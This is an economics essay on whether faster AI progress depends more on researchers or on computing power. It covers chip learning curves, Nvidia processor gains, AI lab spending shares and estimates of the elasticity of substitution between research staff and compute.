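Experience making one generation of memory chips helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial benefit in only two of seven cases, and in the others newcomers could start almost level with established producers. Seven companies entered the market at the 64-kilobit generation. Since a generation lasted three to five years, most of what a factory had learned soon lost its value. On this evidence, larger orders make existing memory chips cheaper but do little to improve the next generation.

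The estimated learning rate may also be too high. Irwin and Klenow had no data on research that companies did after production began, so some of the effect they attribute to experience could come from that research. When they added a time trend, the average fell only to 18 per cent, but the estimates for individual generations ranged from 1 to 32 per cent. We would expect this when experience and time rise together and the data can't separate them. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning after accounting for companies making several generations at once. It also found that learning is strongest at the beginning of a chip's life.

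Memory chips from 1992 are an imperfect guide to AI processors. A foundry makes hundreds of designs on the same process, so what it learns from phone chips may help it make AI chips a year later. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) gives preliminary estimates that foundries do learn from production, but less than people commonly believe. It also finds that much of the knowledge crosses borders, probably in part because chip designers work with foundries in several countries. These results suggest that 20 per cent is more likely too high than too low for a foundry.

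### Wartime orders as an experiment

To test whether orders lower costs, we would like to see demand rise and fall for reasons unrelated to price. The Second World War came close to this because the American military ordered what it needed on the battlefield, largely regardless of cost, and later cut its orders sharply. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses these changes to separate the effect of production experience from the effect of time.

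They collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contracts. One record covers an armoured car made by Ford. Production began in May 1943, peaked at about 400 a month that September and had fallen steeply by the following spring. The hours of work per car kept falling even as Ford made fewer cars.

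Across the three datasets, experience and the passage of time each explained roughly half of the fall in costs. So larger orders made products cheaper, but a simple experience curve would have made the effect look about twice as large as it was. The size of the effect also varied widely between products.

If the same were true of memory chips, a learning rate of 20 per cent in the raw data would mean that doubling cumulative production lowers costs by about 11 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because much of the saving in wartime factories came from workers needing fewer hours per ship or aircraft, while the main costs in a fab are machines. The experiment by Lafond and colleagues supports the view that demand lowers costs, but they couldn't tell whether costs fell because workers had more practice or because manufacturers with large orders did more research.

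### Where AI chips get their speed

AI chips have improved much faster than transistor counts alone would suggest. Nvidia's specifications for its main AI processors show how. Speeds are theoretical maximums, in trillions of operations per second.

| Processor | Year announced | Process | Transistors (billions) | Speed with 16-bit numbers | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Power (watts) |
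|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15 | 21 | 0.7 | 300 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21 | 125 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 80 | 989 | 3.4 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 208 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1,000 |

The V100 was six times as fast as the P100, although it had only 38 per cent more transistors and used the same power. The difference came mostly from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step. Neural networks mostly do such multiplications, so Nvidia could give up some flexibility for speed.

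The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, mostly because Nvidia placed two large chips side by side in one package and connected them so closely that software can treat them as one processor. The transistors hardly shrank, since both products use versions of the same TSMC process.

The table leaves out a further gain from smaller number formats. A chip can do more calculations at once if each number takes up fewer bits, and neural networks tolerate the rounding errors surprisingly well. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 is four times as fast as it is with 16-bit numbers, and about 425 times as fast as the P100 was with 16-bit numbers.

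This factor of 425 is the product of four smaller factors. Each of the B200's two chips has 6.8 times as many transistors as the P100, mostly because the transistors are smaller. Packaging two chips together contributes a factor of 2, and shorter number formats a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 7.8 comes from getting more calculation out of each transistor, mainly through better design. On a logarithmic scale, smaller transistors and larger chips account for about 32 per cent of the gain, packaging for 11 per cent, number formats for 23 per cent and design for 34 per cent.

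Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave smaller transistors even less credit. In a talk in August 2023, he broke down a thousandfold increase over ten years in the speed of running AI models into four factors: 16 from number formats, 12.5 from instructions that do more work at once, 2 from skipping multiplications by zero and only 2.5 from better manufacturing processes. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for about 13 per cent of the increase. His estimate is lower partly because he didn't credit manufacturing with every additional transistor. I would not choose between the two figures, because designers could hardly have built their larger circuits without the extra transistors.

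Some of these gains will be hard to repeat. Number formats have already shrunk from 16 bits to 4, which leaves at most two more halvings, and the gain from introducing tensor cores can't be repeated. Packaging can improve further, but a package with twice as many chips also needs about twice as much silicon, so it improves speed per processor more than speed per dollar. Nvidia's figures for Rubin, its 2026 generation, suggest that progress hasn't stalled yet. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process and has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200, and Nvidia claims it is 3.5 times as fast when training with 4-bit numbers.

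These are maximum speeds, and actual gains are smaller. Memory bandwidth rose about 11-fold from the P100 to the B200 while 16-bit speed rose more than 100-fold, so the newer chip waits for data more often unless programmers reorganise the work.

Performance per dollar has improved more slowly still, by about 30 per cent a year according to Epoch AI. The step from the H100 to the B200 fits that rate. Buyers paid around $30,000 for an H100, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that its successor would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the B200 would give buyers almost twice as much 16-bit calculation per dollar as the H100 did a little over two years earlier.

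However, prices are a poor measure of technical progress during a shortage. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75 per cent, so a processor that costs $25 to make sells for about $100. If competition cut the margin to 50 per cent, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double without any improvement in the chip.

### What would doubling research or output achieve now?

Bloom and colleagues' estimate ends in 2014, before the AI boom, and research budgets have since grown much faster. Nvidia spent $1.5 billion on research in the financial year ending January 2017 and $12.9 billion eight years later. TSMC's research spending rose from about $2.2 billion in 2016 to $6.4 billion in 2024. Adjusted for wages rising 4 per cent a year, the two companies' combined research effort grew by about 17 per cent a year. Transistors per AI processor grew by 33 per cent a year from the P100 to the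 B200, which gives a return of about 2. Measured by performance per dollar, the return is about 1.6.

This update is crude and probably too pessimistic. Like Intel in the earlier table, Nvidia and TSMC are successful companies whose budgets grew faster than the industry's. Nvidia's budget also pays for software and networking, and some of the recent spending is on chips that don't exist yet. Still, the old return of 5 is not a safe assumption for AI chips today.

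Even with a return of 2, research looks more powerful than production experience. With λ at 0.5, doubling research effort would raise transistor numbers to about 1.7 times their trend after five years. Doubling a chip's lifetime output lowers its cost by at most 20 per cent, so a dollar buys up to 1.25 times as many chips, and much of that advantage disappears when the next generation arrives. Production experience matters most when a process is new and yields are low. By the time Nvidia designed the B200, TSMC had been making chips on the same family of processes for years, which helped make such large chips affordable.

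But production also pays for research. Nvidia could increase its research budget almost ninefold because it sold many more chips, and large sales also make it worth designing a chip for a single purpose. Companies spend part of the revenue from additional orders on developing the next chip, which may be why experience curves fit whole product categories so well even though factories carry over little experience from one generation of chips to the next.

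A company that already has the revenue can raise its research spending without waiting for more orders. TSMC's capital expenditure in 2024 was about $30 billion, roughly five times its research budget, so doubling research spending would have cost much less than doubling investment in capacity. Finding several thousand more engineers who know how to develop a new node would have been harder than finding the money.

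## Is AI research short of researchers or of computing power?

Like TSMC, the leading AI companies can find the money they need. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the company's compute growth. It is less clear whether such a company should spend its next billion dollars on researchers or on compute. People who worked in AI before the boom mostly wanted more colleagues, but the leading companies now spend far more on compute than on researchers.

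### What researchers said in 2022

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed American AI researchers in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET published a report in 2023, and the fullest statistics are in a conference paper, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024).

CSET compiled a survey list of 27,172 authors at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 3,894 people in technical AI jobs found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from less than 2 per cent of the people listed. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities and 29 per cent in industry. CSET collected another 47 responses through personal networks, and including them did not change the core results.

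Gelles and colleagues asked each researcher about the project that had contributed most to the field. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If a project's budget doubled, 52 per cent said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would buy compute and a similar share would collect or clean data.

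The answers about changed plans were less one-sided. Researchers rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43 per cent had never rejected a project because of compute. But 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

They also expected compute to matter less in future. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade or would drive it over the next.

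| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics spent less money on compute but reported about as many GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour). Some academics may have used older, slower processors, which would hide a real difference in computing power. Academics also reported more often that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the future.

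How much compute people already used made a bigger difference than where they worked. Heavy users worried more about running short, and CSET found that they more often chose compute as their top budget priority. Perhaps they had chosen methods that need a lot of compute, while others avoided them. One researcher told CSET about deliberately picking projects that didn't need compute, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of them.

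The survey is weaker evidence of a talent shortage than it first appears, because researchers may rate talent as essential even where something else limits progress. The answers about a doubled budget are better evidence because they show what people would add, but they mostly describe university projects, where a modest grant pays for a doctoral student.

The projects were also tiny by current standards. The highest category in the survey began at 500,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 processors for 90 to 165 days, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Even the low ends of both ranges imply 86 million GPU-hours, more than 170 times that threshold. Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute already limited progress towards more general models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers, who have since become central to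 the field.

We would learn more by asking the same questions inside OpenAI or Anthropic today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) was still proposing such a survey of research managers in September 2026. For now, the companies' spending is the best guide to what they think they lack.

### Staff and chips have grown together

The leading AI companies roughly doubled or tripled their staff every year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, The Information reported. By March 2026 OpenAI was planning to nearly double its staff to 8,000 within the year, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). It must have had a little over 4,000 employees at that point, so its staff had slightly more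 than doubled each year since the end of 2023.

The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than total staff. OpenAI is hiring many of its new employees to sell more to businesses, and Epoch AI found that the increase in job advertisements at AI companies was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. Comparisons between companies are also rough. Epoch AI points out, for example, that a count for Google's AI division leaves out support staff whom a count for OpenAI would include.

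The computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That average includes a surge in 2023, when the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year. Since 2024, these additions have grown an estimated 2.5 times a year. If that continues, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth has already slowed to 2.6 times a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

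Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster, roughly quadrupling each year. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

If OpenAI's compute tripled each year while its staff doubled, compute per employee rose by half each year. If staff also tripled, compute per employee stayed the same. AI companies have both hired more people and rented more chips, which they would have little reason to do if compute or talent were their only limit. They seem to believe that extra researchers and extra compute are worth more in combination.

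### What the spending shares imply

Cottier and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated in 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. More recent figures compiled by Epoch AI are roughly consistent with this. They cover Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute, so staff made up 25 per cent of the total for the two. At Z.ai the share was 28 per cent. Anthropic's share in 2025 was certainly below 41 per cent, because that figure combines staff with all remaining costs. None of these companies separates researchers from other staff.

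Economists can estimate elasticities from budget shares. A company that expects more progress from another million dollars of compute than from another million in salaries should move money into compute until the advantage disappears. Cunningham and colleagues show that once a company has balanced its spending this way, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of the budget. If a third of the budget goes to salaries and the rest to compute, 1 per cent more researchers would add about 0.33 per cent to research effort, and 1 per cent more compute would add about 0.67 per cent.

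These numbers measure managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. The method also assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the current price, which has not been true of compute in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry could not meet full demand even with record investment. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and Anthropic began to meter usage during peak hours on weekdays, according to Tech Brew (2026). When a company can't get all the chips it would buy at the current price, the share of its budget spent on chips understates how useful more chips would be.

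Customers and researchers also compete for the same chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Giving researchers a thousand more processors means turning away customers who would pay to use them, so research can be short of compute even at a company that has an enormous amount of it.

### Most research compute goes into trials

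Researchers use much more compute to decide which ideas to include in a model than they use for the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its research compute in 2024 using figures that journalists had seen in documents for investors. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which put research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion.

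Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs from the size of the models or the number of processors. The largest estimate was for GPT-4.5, at about $390 million based on the midpoints of the ranges for processors, days and rental prices. The total for all released models was about $500 million, and the remaining 90 per cent of the spending went on everything else.

The result doesn't depend much on the guess of two years. Final runs made up 8 per cent of the total if the true period was three years, and 12 per cent if the $1 billion was the full cost for the year. Calling the remainder "experiments" is imprecise, because it includes generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released, as well as trials of new methods.

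In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai by comparing each company's accounts with the estimated cost of the models it released.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
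| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure is very uncertain because about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training costs come from a single video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's family, MiniMax's figure would be about 12 per cent.

These are also shares of spending. Trials get less calculation out of each dollar than final runs do, because processors sit idle when trials crash, need debugging or wait for one another. If OpenAI's trials got half as much calculation per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17 per cent of the calculation instead of 9.6 per cent, and trials would still account for most of it.

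Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier should need fewer trials, because it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

### Why a good idea needs compute

Testing a change takes a lot of computing power because many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Researchers therefore test a promising change on models of several sizes to see whether it still helps the larger ones. They may also have to repeat a test, since two training runs with identical settings can give slightly different results.

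Suppose the final run of a new model needs 100 units of computing power. The team first tries 30 ideas at one unit each, which takes 30 units. It then tests the best five again at ten units each, which takes another 50, and runs two rehearsals at 30 each. The trials use 140 units in all, to examine only 30 ideas. OpenAI's ratio of roughly nine to one leaves room for more ideas, but still a limited number.

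More researchers could help by proposing better ideas for the same 30 trials, or by recognising failures early and so saving compute. But if a team already has more plausible ideas than it can test, extra researchers whose ideas are no better will mostly add to the backlog.

Some methods also need a lot of compute to pay off after researchers have found them. To see why, let C be the compute used to train a model and suppose that its error falls as C rises:

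error = a × C^(−α)

The exponent α describes how quickly the error falls. Now compare an old method with a new one that has a larger exponent. The gain from the new method is the factor by which the old one would need more compute to reach the same error. This gain is proportional to

C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same for small and large models. If the new exponent is 30 per cent larger, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, because 10^0.3 is about 2. A company that increases its compute 10,000-fold would see a gain 16 times as large without any new invention.

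### How much algorithmic progress came from scale

This effect may explain most of the measured progress in training algorithms. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.) In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

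They first removed important innovations of the period from a small modern model and measured how much efficiency it lost. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested contributed less than another factor of 10. The combined factor was therefore less than 100, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

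Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes using two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM reads a text word by word and was the standard design for language until about 2017. The Transformer processes all the words at once and has been the basis of nearly every large language model since. Its advantage grew with compute, as in the formula above, whereas most other innovations helped small and large models about equally. The researchers extrapolated to larger models and could account for a total gain of 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

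Cunningham and colleagues summarise the efficiency gains as 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over eleven years, that compounds to about 86 times for small models and about 24,000 times at the frontier. On this account, researchers deserve less credit for the past decade's steady gains than it seemed, because much of the improvement came from using one invention with more and more compute.

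The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on models far smaller than frontier models, and a slightly different exponent would greatly change the total. Testing innovations on a small model could also underestimate those that help only large models.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the size of the gain also depends on the baseline. If we compare every later model with an LSTM, the Transformer seems to deliver new progress each year as models grow, but most of that progress disappears if we use an early Transformer as the baseline. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have contributed only about a factor of 10, or about 1.3 times a year over eight years. The early Transformer seems the more useful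 baseline for judging recent research, because nobody would train an LSTM at the frontier today.

Pretraining is only part of the work, though. Companies have also learned to choose better data and to train models further after pretraining, for example to reason through problems before answering. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of the combined efficiency gains, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. The gap shows that people outside the companies can't measure recent progress well. If the higher estimate is roughly right, most recent gains come from work that Gundlach and colleagues did not study, and it is unclear how much of that work depends on scale.

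### Ideas and engineering

The history of language models only partly fits the expectation that new concepts come from talented people and engineering improvements come from large amounts of compute.

The Transformer is the clearest conceptual advance. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight processors, or 672 GPU-hours, not counting failed attempts. A university could have afforded the whole project. But GPT-3, which OpenAI used in 2020 to show how capable the design could become, took more than 10,000 times as much computation to train.

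The invention also built on earlier work. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a model weigh how relevant each word is to the others. Researchers had been adding attention to older designs for translation systems since 2014. The Google team kept attention and left out the older parts. This fits Sandberg's view that inventions in AI depend on earlier ones.

Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in March 2022, was a feat of engineering that introduced no new type of model. The team trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They found that companies had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. To check this, they trained a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's previous best on more than four times as much text. It used the same amount of compute and performed better. Even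 a brilliant theorist could hardly have found the right proportions without running the models, and the check alone took about 25,000 times as much calculation as training the largest Transformer of 2017.

But some engineering needs very little compute. In May 2022 researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that gives the same result as the standard method but moves less data in and out of a processor's memory. On eight processors, they trained a small language model in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days for a widely used program. The work required a detailed understanding of the hardware. A company short of people with this skill can waste a great deal of compute, because its processors do less useful work when they run inefficient programs.

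Whether AI research is shorter of researchers or of computing power depends partly on the problem. Computing power matters most when small tests can't predict what will happen at full size. If a small test is enough but few people would think of running it, talent matters more.

### What researchers' pay shows

Pay for AI researchers was already high before the boom. DeepMind's staff costs in 2016 were about $345,000 per employee, and OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid its research director Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year. By 2025 OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, and Meta was reportedly offering a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Part of this increase reflects the rising value of AI companies' shares.

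Even so, the companies spend more on compute than on people. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute cost more than salaries, marketing and all other expenses combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than $6 million for each of the 8,000 people it planned to employ by the end of the year.

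Large compute budgets can explain very high pay. Suppose a researcher decides how to use $500 million of compute a year, and her judgement makes it 5 per cent more productive. She is worth $25 million a year to the company, while a colleague who makes it 3 per cent more productive is worth $15 million. If the compute budget triples, both values triple, and so does the $10 million gap between them. Salaries can therefore rise steeply even if researchers become no scarcer.

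A thousand average researchers might add less than one exceptional researcher, because many of them would be waiting to use the same processors. A company may therefore be right to pay a fortune for that researcher instead of hiring a thousand average ones.

Knowing a company's secrets also raises a researcher's pay. A researcher who has spent two years at a leading company knows which ideas failed there, so a rival that hires her can skip some of its own trials. If those trials would have cost $200 million, even a very large salary is a bargain. The rival catches up faster, but the hire adds little new knowledge to the field.

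A wider shortage of researchers is still possible. OpenAI's stock awards average $1.5 million across all its employees, which suggests that high pay isn't confined to a few famous researchers, although a small number of people may hold much of the total. To tell whether the shortage extends beyond top researchers, we would need to know what companies pay ordinary research engineers and how long those jobs stay vacant. Job advertisements are a poor substitute for this data because companies often recruit researchers through personal contacts.

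The companies can also use AI coding agents for routine research work. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of these agents has recently been doubling about every month. The agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so a company that uses them to relieve a shortage of engineers needs even more compute.

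## Which would speed AI research more: twice the researchers or twice the compute?

AI companies have added staff and chips together, so there are few cases where one grew and the other didn't. To estimate the effect of each alone, economists fit a formula to the companies' data or look for events that changed one much more than the other.

### A formula for combining people and compute

The usual choice is the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) formula:

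F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute and L is the number of researchers. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute matters relative to researchers. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which the formula assumes is the same at any ratio of compute to researchers. ρ is shorthand to keep the formula short. If σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and we need a simpler formula, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

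Suppose the weights are equal and today's compute and staff both count as 1, so effort is also 1. The company then doubles its researchers and keeps compute the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, the bracket is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75, and effort rises to 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33. The table shows the results for other values.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with twice the researchers | With ten times | With unlimited researchers |
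|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Whether σ is 0.5 or 2.58 makes little difference for a single doubling but a great deal for a tenfold increase. If σ is 0.1, the first doubling captures practically the whole gain, and further hiring adds almost nothing. Values just below 1 also impose a ceiling, but a high one. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, equivalent to a σ of 0.83, and gets a ceiling of about 30 times the present pace.

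With equal weights, doubling the compute gives the same numbers as doubling the researchers. So σ determines how much a company can speed up research by adding only one input, while γ determines which input would help more if doubled. We need to know both, and neither is easy to measure.

### Two estimates from the same companies

For a long time, people mostly assumed a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used 1 in its main model and compared this with other values. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

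Their method relies on the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If they are complements, the ratio should barely move. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Their estimate fell to −0.10 in a second version, which assumes that research needs experiments nearly as large as the company's newest model and measures the number of such experiments a company can run. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

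Statistical error can't explain the gap. Even after allowing for mistakes in the underlying data, the 95 per cent range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute, which is entirely above 1, and −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier experiments, which is entirely below 1.

The same history can support both results. Suppose, for example, that compute becomes four times cheaper relative to pay, and companies respond by buying 36 times as much research compute per employee. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, because 4^2.58 is about 36. But suppose the newest models also come to need 100 times as much training compute over the same years. An experiment at that scale is then 25 times as expensive relative to pay, and companies can run only 0.36 times as many per employee. The implied elasticity is about 0.32, because experiments per employee have fallen much less than their price has risen.

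In both descriptions, spending on compute has risen ninefold relative to spending on staff. If compute is the input, companies rushed to buy it because it had become cheap, whereas if experiments are the input, companies paid more for them because they couldn't do without them.

### How far to trust the estimates

Research compute is the weakest part of the data, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it for most years. They took the training compute of each company's published models and assumed that research compute was always a third of it. This ratio comes from OpenAI's reported spending on "training" and "research" in 2024, and Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

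Whitfill and Wu assume that spending on trials and other development work is a third of spending on final training runs. That ratio is almost certainly too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on development work as on final training runs, which would make the assumed ratio about 27 times too small. If the error were the same for every company in every year, it would not affect the result, because the method uses only changes in compute per employee.

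The ratio has probably changed, though. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's final training run shrank between those two models, while its projected spending on all R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These changes came after the period the data cover, but similar shifts could have happened earlier and caused large errors. If the true ratio had risen ninefold while compute became 30 times cheaper relative to pay, the raw-compute estimate would be about 0.65 too low.

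The fixed ratio is an even bigger problem for the version with frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore have no variation in the input whose effect they want to measure, and they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

It also weakens their argument against the raw-compute version. They point out that if that version were right, accounting for training compute should not change the result, yet it changes enormously. But their research compute is training compute divided by three, so they have added a variable nearly identical to the one they are trying to explain. This would tend to change the result even if the raw-compute version were right.

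The figures for staff and pay are uncertain too. The headcounts include salespeople and managers. DeepMind published its staff costs, as did OpenAI for a few years, but most other pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites and are based on the assumption that salary is 40 per cent of total pay. That assumption is hard to believe for a decade in which AI companies' shares rose sharply.

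Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions. Most results were similar, but the raw-compute estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 onward and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the 0.89 estimate as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 and the original estimate was above 1.

A more basic problem is that companies bought more compute partly because OpenAI and others discovered that larger models work better. They might have done so even if prices hadn't fallen, in which case the method overestimates how readily companies substitute compute for researchers.

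I expect the truth lies between the two versions. Some tests have to grow with the models, so raw compute overstates how much a company can find out. But researchers also learn a lot from small models, and the frontier version can account for this only if they never get better at it. The elasticity probably also depends on the length of time considered. A team can't do much about a shortage of processors this month, but over two years it can choose research that needs fewer of them.

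Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still mentions only that compute for experiments "could be a strong complement" to research labour, and leaves compute's role to later work.

### What the companies' budgets imply

Budget shares give an estimate of γ if a company has balanced its spending. If MPK is the extra effort from one more unit of compute, which costs r, and MPL is the extra effort from one more researcher, who costs w, balanced spending means that

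MPK ÷ r = MPL ÷ w

Multiplying both sides by what the company spends on each input gives

(MPK × K) ÷ (MPL × L) = rK ÷ wL

The left side is the ratio of the two elasticities, and the right side is the ratio of spending on the two inputs. If doubling both inputs doubles effort, the elasticities add up to 1, so each equals its input's share of spending.

The answer depends heavily on whose spending we use. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses the split for American research organisations in general, with 20 per cent going to equipment and other capital and the remaining 80 per cent to people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a similar figure of about 70 per cent for labour's share of American R&D spending.

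OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries in 2024. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) start from $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59 per cent of the total. Compute's share rises to about 75 per cent when they count only research staff, include stock awards and use a broader definition of R&D. If we instead compare the salaries with the $4.5 billion spent on all R&D compute except final training runs, the share is 87 per cent, which is probably too high because it leaves out stock awards.

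The table shows what these shares would mean if σ were 1.

| Whose spending | Share of compute or capital | Effort with twice the compute | Effort with twice the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research organisations | 20% | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| OpenAI, salaries and "research" compute | 59% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill's adjusted figure | 75% | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| OpenAI, salaries and all R&D compute except final runs | 87% | 1.82 | 1.10 |

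American computing capacity doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk's low elasticity of 0.2 roughly explains this, because it implies that five doublings of compute produce one doubling of output. But their index of AI test results doubled every two and a half to three years. They suspect that AI research took a growing share of the world's computers, which their data don't capture. Writing a paper also costs little compared with training a leading model, so I would use OpenAI's shares for a frontier company and Douglas and Verstyuk's for a university department.

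Based on OpenAI's split of spending between compute and staff, doubling the compute would raise research effort more than doubling the researchers, but it would also cost more. If compute takes two-thirds of the budget, doubling it costs twice as much as doubling the staff. A manager can't use this method to decide which is the better buy, because it assumes that the last dollar spent on each was equally useful.

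That assumption may be wrong at present. Chips are scarce, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill for 2026 reflects the needs it forecast in 2025.

### The return to research in AI and in chips

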